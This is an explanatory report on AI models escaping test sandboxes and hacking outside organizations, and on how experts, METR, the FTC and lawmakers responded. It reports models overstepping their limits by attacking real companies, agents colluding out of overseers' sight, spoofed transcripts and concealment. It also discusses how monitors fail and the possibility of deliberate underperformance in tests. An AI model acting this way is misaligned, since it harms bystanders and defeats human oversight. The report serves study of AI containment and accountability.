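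| Notification | Contacted three organizations on July 27; had notified all affected parties by September 9 | Had notified GitHub, affected users and other parties by August 4 | Disclosed the breach publicly on July 21 |
| Outside review | METR, under an agreement announced on September 9 | METR, with access to the transcripts | Stated in August that it intended to involve outside organizations |

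## What security experts asked for

Within a day of Anthropic's first disclosure, security experts began telling reporters what the company should change. Most worked for companies that sell security products or services, and some recommended the kind of product their employer sells. Public agencies and researchers published longer guidance between September and November. Both groups generally wanted testers to rely on technical controls instead of a model's restraint, and to give a model only the access its task requires. They disagreed more about how completely to isolate a test and how binding the rules should be.

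### Isolation that doesn't depend on the model

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a company that sells tools for checking software, wanted testers to put the boundary "in the infrastructure". In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026), he pointed out that one of the three models Anthropic had disclosed by then stopped after recognizing a real target, while Opus 4.7 did not. He argued that safety shouldn't depend on which model happens to stop. Anthropic's reruns in September strengthened his case by suggesting that even the model that stopped had done so by chance.

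Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture, which sells cybersecurity services, wanted a true air gap, with no connection between the test machines and outside networks. In CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, he said that agents will look for a weakness in one layer and use it to reach the next. That describes OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's, but an air gap would have stopped the Claude models too, because a wrong software setting can't open a route where there is no physical link.

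A complete air gap around a partner's test is difficult because large models usually run in the developer's data center, and the test software has to exchange text with them. The model would have to run inside the air gap, so the developer would have to give the partner a copy of the weights, which someone might steal, or bring the partner into its own sealed facility. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem by allowing only a connection to the model's API, but that connection still has to be protected.

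The US government's guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also does not call for an air gap. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote it with the NSA and CISA. The guidance recommends a strict list of permitted connections where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. It also advises testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

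*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face attack, recommends treating hacking agents as hostile programs and mapping everything they can reach, including shared storage and the servers that supply software packages. In Irregular's tests, the map would have needed to include the other machines in the exercise, because the Opus 4.6 checkpoint and the research model reached the internet through them.

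### Permissions and human approval

In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Roland Palmer of JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, said each agent should have its own identity, an assigned owner and limited permissions that can be revoked immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate, a public body that sells no such software, similarly recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026).

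In the Mythos 5 test, limiting where the credentials worked would have helped more than limiting how long they lasted. The model used credentials from inside the exercise to reach the internet around its thirtieth action, perhaps before even short-lived credentials would have expired. Credentials that worked only on the simulated network would have blocked that route. An assigned owner might have noticed the January case sooner.

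In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar recommends that potential victims, too, make identity a primary control, because stolen credentials are as useful to a machine as to a person. He works for Sophos, which sells security products. The advice is sound, since the Claude models got in through weak passwords and exposed credentials. But it relies on companies that never agreed to take part in a test to help contain it.

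*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Kok Tin Gan, cofounder of the security firm NyxLab, wanted organizations to decide which actions require approval. Approving every action would be impractical, because 5,000 runs of 1,000 actions each would produce five million requests, which would take nearly 14,000 hours to review at ten seconds each. Testers could instead require approval for rare actions that might affect outsiders, such as opening an account or publishing software. Mythos 5 would have triggered such a rule when it first tried to get an email address, long before it uploaded the package.

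A reviewer also needs enough context to make a good decision. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026), a researcher at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, argues that reviewers should see the possible consequences, the supporting evidence and any uncertainty. A person who saw only a request to publish a package might have approved it, because the challenge seemed to call for it.

### Monitoring and shutdown

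Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace, which sells software that detects unusual behavior, told SecureWorld that security teams need to see which resources an agent uses and how its behavior changes over time. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, proposed having a second AI system read the tested model's output. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), he also suggested asking the model to look for flaws in the sandbox before the test. Anthropic included both of his ideas in its August practices.

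Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the US agencies warn against relying only on AI monitors. Johnson also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on such monitors because there is too much data for people to read. The Mythos 5 attack shows the danger, since a monitor based on Claude mostly accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

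Lu proposes combining fixed controls with several supervisors that use different models or kinds of evidence. A network rule can block access to the public internet whatever the model is planning, so a simple control can restrain a very capable model. Fixed controls work best for conditions that are easy to check. Judging whether publishing a package could hurt someone requires context, and several supervisors may all miss the same risk.

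Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, included kill switches in her list of controls. The Australian guidance asks operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures. Lu explains that stopping the agent may not be enough because it may have started other programs, scheduled tasks or delegated work to other agents. Lu recommends recording everything an agent starts, canceling all of it together, revoking the agent's access, and having a separate program verify that nothing is still running.

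Even stopping the runs wouldn't have undone the damage in the Claude incidents, because the research model's remote-control script would have remained on a company's application and Mythos 5's package would have remained on PyPI. Lu acknowledges this limit and concludes that preventing an escape matters more.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. That ability would have been of little use to Anthropic during the four intrusions, because nobody there knew that anything needed to be stopped.

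### Independent checks on testers

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, argues that testers should check the whole system together, including the model, network, monitors and outside partners. Irregular's environment shows why, because it had internet access while the prompt said there was none. Either can be legitimate in a test, so only someone who compared the two would have noticed the contradiction.

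The US guidance recommends independent auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would put outside evaluators in developers' offices, where they could examine sandboxes, permissions and credentials before anything went wrong. The paper acknowledges that developers may resist, because details of their sandboxes and network rules could help an attacker. An auditor could reduce that risk by testing connections on site without copying the configuration.

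Like Anthropic, Lu wants checks repeated as test environments change, but Lu also suggests reusing evidence from earlier checks. An auditor could examine Irregular's basic environment thoroughly once, then check only what changes for each test. That would fit Irregular's short schedule better than a full check each time.

Johnson also reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. A security firm would probably be better at finding an open connection, while AI researchers would be better at explaining what a model did with it. Reviewing the intrusions involves both tasks, so the best team would include both.

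### Voluntary guidance and the case for rules

The US guidance of October 16, which calls advanced AI "super intelligence," defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises explicit or implicit limits. A footnote includes exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the Claude intrusions seem to qualify, although they probably fall outside California's narrower reporting law. The guidance also covers near misses, so testers could learn from an open connection before a model uses it to attack anyone.

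The agencies ask organizations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance mainly addresses organizations that train or test agents, and because it is voluntary, victims can't rely on being told about an incident.

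Britain has also started with voluntary measures. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't aim to impose requirements. It would have little power to do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models.

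Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the AI security company Corridor, told Michigan Public that developers could investigate incidents together and set industry-wide standards before governments do. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the idea of a body like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, so a similar body would have much more power than an agreement to follow good practice.

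Andrew Yoon of the research group CivAI and other researchers wanted oversight of tests inside the labs, according to Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a federal framework completed in August, but Morris notes that the government's plan to assess models before release didn't cover incidents earlier in development. One of the four Claude models was never intended for general release, so a check tied to release might have missed it.

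Morris also reports that researchers think people largely know how to secure these tests but are discouraged by cost and competition. This is the strongest argument for binding rules, because the developer saves the money while outsiders bear much of the risk. The argument for waiting is that detailed technical rules could soon become outdated, and the US agencies expect new solutions to keep changing how their practices work. A short rule requiring testers to verify isolation and report break-ins would be less likely to become outdated.

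### The skeptics

Constellation Research suspected that Anthropic's July disclosure was partly marketing. Its analyst Esteban Kolsky thought Anthropic was comparing its talent with OpenAI's. The firm also noticed that Anthropic had emphasized its newest model's good behavior, which might encourage customers to upgrade.

The suspicion about the newest model was reasonable. Anthropic had suggested, with caveats, that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but its later tests of the same models gave little support for this. Still, a marketing motive doesn't easily explain why Anthropic later disclosed a fourth intrusion, a deleted user account and evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually misaligned.

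Other skeptics thought ordinary security would have been enough. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). In the same article, Robert Costello of Merlin Group said he expected leading AI companies to design systems that assume people will make mistakes. Axios also noted that a growing number of startups were selling sandbox security, so companies could profit from this diagnosis too.

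These skeptics are right about the four Claude intrusions, since a properly sealed network would have protected outsiders. But basic precautions might not have been enough at OpenAI or AISI, and an open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* objects to the label "rogue AI" because the term gives engineers little guidance. The paper also notes that Gemini stopped only after entering three organizations' systems, using a guessed password in one case and exposed credentials in the other two. A model's good judgment may therefore come too late to protect the victim.

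### Realism against safety

The main objection to stricter isolation, which Irregular raised, is that a sealed test can underestimate a model's abilities. Morris adds that the problem grows as models improve, because better models need harder tests, and more complicated environments give testers more chances to make mistakes.

How realistic a test needs to be depends on its purpose. A test of what a model *can* do doesn't have to fool the model if it tries its best. Testers can tell it that the network is artificial, though a model that recognizes a test might deliberately perform worse. Realism matters more in a test of what a model *would* do if it thought real people could be harmed. But giving the model access to real people is also hardest to justify in that kind of test, because the tester doesn't yet know whether it will hurt anyone.

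One compromise is to copy parts of the internet, such as a package registry, into the sandbox. A fixed copy will soon be out of date and won't contain everything the model looks for. Testers could record the model's failed requests and add the missing material before the next run.

Another option is to have an AI model invent the replies of outside services, as AISI did with Petri. This can cover services nobody thought to copy, but it can't show whether an attack would work on real software.

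A short list of permitted connections lets the model get current information from real services. The list has to restrict actions as well as addresses, as Mythos 5's use of GitHub in AISI's test showed. An internal service can also provide a way out. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* reports that in OpenAI's incident, the models communicated through a shared Artifactory service, a store for software packages, and later reached the public internet.

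Testers could also keep most runs sealed and connect only a few. That would put fewer people at risk, but even a few connected runs might not be safe. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. If each new run carried the same independent risk, ten connected runs would have about a 90% chance of at least one such incident. A person or an automatic control would still have to be ready to stop each run.

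Lu's design keeps more realism by using two boundaries. Testers relax selected safeguards inside the inner sandbox but keep the outer containment in force. If the model escapes from the inner sandbox, they can watch what it does next without putting outsiders at risk. Monitoring gives the model no feedback that might change its behavior. Testers stop the run if it threatens the outer boundary, exceeds agreed limits or becomes impossible to monitor properly.

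Lu's approach differs from Anthropic's blocking monitor, which ends a run when it flags an action. Ending the run is safer when testers aren't sure the environment is sealed, as these incidents showed. Inside a verified outer boundary, however, it may stop the test just as the model begins to show how it would misbehave. Lu's approach would provide more evidence there, but only if the boundary holds.

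A sealed environment with good copies of outside services therefore seems the best default. Testers who want a live connection could first show how much it improves the model's results on the same challenges. If the improvement is small, there is little reason to put outsiders at risk.

### How Anthropic's measures compare

Anthropic may have planned some of its changes before it heard the experts' advice. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* reported that Anthropic had already promised wider monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on vendors in its July 30 post. The comparison below shows where Anthropic's measures match what the experts asked for, whether or not the experts influenced them.

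| Demand | What Anthropic says it adopted | What it hasn't announced |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | Hardened sandboxes, no internet by default, a check before each partner test | A full air gap, or an end to exceptions for connected tests |
| Limited permissions | API keys kept outside the sandbox, a stated scope for each test | Short-lived credentials within exercises, or an assigned owner for each agent |
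| Human approval | Alerts to a person after a monitor flags an action | Approval before actions that could affect outsiders |
| Live monitoring and shutdown | Monitors that block an action and end the run | Error rates, or a check that everything the agent started has stopped |
| Checks on vendors | Required practices and a promise of more assurance work | Independent certification or regular outside inspections |
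| Common standards | Published practices for its own partners | A binding standard shared with other developers |

Anthropic could meet most of the remaining demands by itself. It could hire an auditor to certify test environments, publish the monitors' error rates, and require approval before a model opens an account or publishes code. Certification seems the most urgent, because the new rules still appear to let partners check their own work.

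A binding standard would need a government or industry body with the power to enforce it. Anthropic could bind its partners to its own rules by contract, but those rules wouldn't apply to other developers' tests. Under a common standard, all of Irregular's clients could rely on one audit of the parts of its environment they share.

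## Outside review of Anthropic's account

The evaluator METR agreed in September to investigate the four intrusions. It doesn't appear to have published any results by early December, so Anthropic's account remains largely unchecked. Meanwhile, METR has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's safety work, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded documents and testimony from the company.

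### METR's investigation of the intrusions

Anthropic announced the agreement with METR, which covers all four incidents, on September 9. Anthropic described METR's access as wide-ranging. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which the two organizations can agree to extend. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR promised to publish its findings and the terms of its access.

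The wider set of transcripts is useful because Anthropic's July search missed a whole group of runs. Employees may explain things that no transcript records, such as what Anthropic and Irregular told each other about internet access. But Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention Irregular's staff or the victims' own logs. Without Irregular's account, METR may struggle to establish how the misunderstanding between the two companies arose.

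Muncaster (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the announcement came a day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. The Financial Times story can't have prompted the METR review, since Anthropic had said on August 31 that it was planning one.

If the eight weeks began on September 9, they ended on November 4. METR's list of updates, which ran to November 5, included no report on the Claude intrusions. The list also left out METR's August report on OpenAI, so it isn't complete, but a finished investigation of Claude would probably have attracted press coverage. It isn't publicly clear whether Anthropic and METR extended the agreement. The delay alone doesn't suggest that Anthropic is blocking publication, because investigating four incidents spread over several months could easily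 take more than eight weeks.

### What an investigation could settle

On July 28, two days before Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, METR published a framework for outside investigations of AI models' propensities, meaning what models tend to do rather than what they can do. It covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need, and how they should share their findings. Investigators following it would examine both how Claude reached the internet and whether it would behave the same way elsewhere.

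METR has done this kind of work before. In May it published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the closest precedent for an outside review. Its staff spent six days at OpenAI and published their report on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarizes the findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents wanted to learn how the scoring software worked for ExploitGym, the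 hacking test they were taking. It also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

Anthropic's finding that Claude concealed nothing rests mostly on transcripts. The spoofed transcripts show that such records can be faked, so an investigator should compare Claude's with network logs that the model couldn't have altered. There is no evidence that any of Claude's transcripts are false, but the comparison is fairly easy to do.

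Checking that Anthropic found every incident would be harder. Its large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people reading one a minute, 40 hours a week, would read only about 1.3% of them in eight weeks, and long transcripts take far more than a minute. A better method would be to plant disguised copies of the known incidents among ordinary transcripts and count how many the search catches. If it caught 90 out of 100, the investigators could estimate its catch rate for similar incidents at roughly 83% to 94%. Anthropic's own check is much less precise because it used only four known incidents.

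METR could also repeat the reruns that Anthropic based its diagnosis on, using different graders, and extend them to the Opus 4.6 checkpoint. It could measure the new blocking monitors' catch and false-alarm rates, which Anthropic hasn't published.

### METR's October review of the Risk Report

On October 20, METR published a review of "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", a section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The review is separate from the investigation of the intrusions. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and still find serious errors in Anthropic's account of the intrusions.

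Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and these capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

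Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

That is a much weaker endorsement than the word "low" suggests. Limited ability is reassuring only as long as the ability stays limited, and Anthropic had released the more capable Mythos 5.1 seven weeks before the review appeared. Both safeguards and alignment fell short in the intrusions, which also supports METR's decision not to rely much on either.

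The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public Risk Report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers have to take this on trust because the reviewers couldn't share the examples, but the conclusion is unfavorable to Anthropic and nobody could have drawn it from the public version. METR also had earlier reason for concern, because in March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

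METR worked only from the internal Risk Report and had to accept Anthropic's right to redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic used neither right, but that doesn't protect future reviewers. METR said the changes it made after Anthropic's comments were minor and didn't affect its conclusions.

### Employee-like access, with redactions

Anthropic soon offered METR better terms. On October 15, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the six-member team's conclusions. But Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

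The first results under closer access came on November 5 and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

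According to METR's companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing.

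This arrangement keeps readers from mistaking a censored report for a complete one, but it doesn't let them check the conclusions. The missing evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, which makes it harder to rely on METR's reading alone.

Similar redactions might do less damage to a report on the intrusions. Disclosing how many systems a model entered, or when a monitor would have stopped it, would tell a competitor little that is useful. Details of the training environments that may have caused Mythos 5's behavior are more sensitive. METR might therefore be able to publish a full account of what happened but only a partial account of why.

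### METR's independence

The strongest objection to relying on METR comes from a newsletter article, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges writes that financial auditors would have to withdraw over conflicts of this kind.

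Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR did the OpenAI investigation without payment, and Anthropic's announcement of the Claude investigation doesn't mention a fee. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, so it probably doesn't depend on fees from any one developer.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is more serious. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator can't own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Yet the METR team uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. There are good security reasons for this, especially since attackers stole one of METR's API keys earlier in the year, though that key only gave access to public models. But an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic.

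In its published work, METR called a host's main risk assessment "far from adequate," which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their questions.

More evaluators would reduce the reliance on METR. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check METR's results.

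### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can investigate Anthropic without the company's consent. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

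Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC can ask a court to enforce such demands, so it is better placed than METR to obtain emails or contracts that a company would prefer to keep private. Those documents could show whether anyone at Anthropic knew about the internet connection before July and what the company had agreed with Irregular about checking the sandbox.

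The FTC's legal questions are narrower than METR's, and answering them doesn't require working out whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions, so the agency would have to look at what Anthropic told its customers about safety. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The chat company's users might fit this test, since they couldn't have avoided an attack by a model they had never heard of.

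The public may also learn little from the inquiry. The FTC normally keeps the material it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and it can settle or close an investigation without publishing most of the evidence. It hasn't published its questions to Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether they cover all four intrusions.

### Questions from lawmakers

Representative Casar's letter of September 2 is the clearest example of a lawmaker questioning Anthropic about the Claude intrusions. A single member of Congress can publish and criticize a company's answers but can't compel better ones. That takes a subpoena from a committee or the full House or Senate.

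Voluntary answers can also be wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as "evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better and took responsibility.

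The letter's wording was close to Anthropic's July diagnosis. But a model can be misaligned without having a goal of its own, so a lawmaker who read only the letter could have wrongly concluded that fixing the network would solve the problem.

Other political attention has been less direct. Painter's written testimony to the Senate on September 30 concerned the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in AI agent incidents. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne objected to reports that the UK institute hadn't received Mythos 5.1 before release, but his complaint wasn't about the intrusions.

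### Who controls the evidence

The reviewers differ most in how they get their evidence and what they can publish.

| Reviewer | Source of evidence | Limits on publication | Power to compel answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, investigation of the intrusions | Transcripts and staff interviews under an agreement with Anthropic | METR has promised to publish its findings and terms | None |
| METR, October 20 review | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | None |
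| METR, November 5 assessment | Extensive non-public data from Anthropic | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | None |
| FTC | Documents and testimony it demands | Usually confidential unless it brings a case | Yes, through the courts |
| Individual member of Congress | Answers Anthropic chooses to give | Can publish them | None without a subpoena |

METR has the expertise to test Anthropic's explanation of the models' behavior, but it depends on the company's cooperation. The FTC can force Anthropic to hand over records, but it has less reason to study the models and may never share what it finds with METR.

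The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, combines these powers. It can subpoena evidence, draws on the technical knowledge of the companies involved, and publishes its own conclusions about the cause. No American agency has the same role for AI incidents. Until one does, the fullest public explanation of the Claude intrusions will probably have to come from METR, on terms Anthropic has agreed to.
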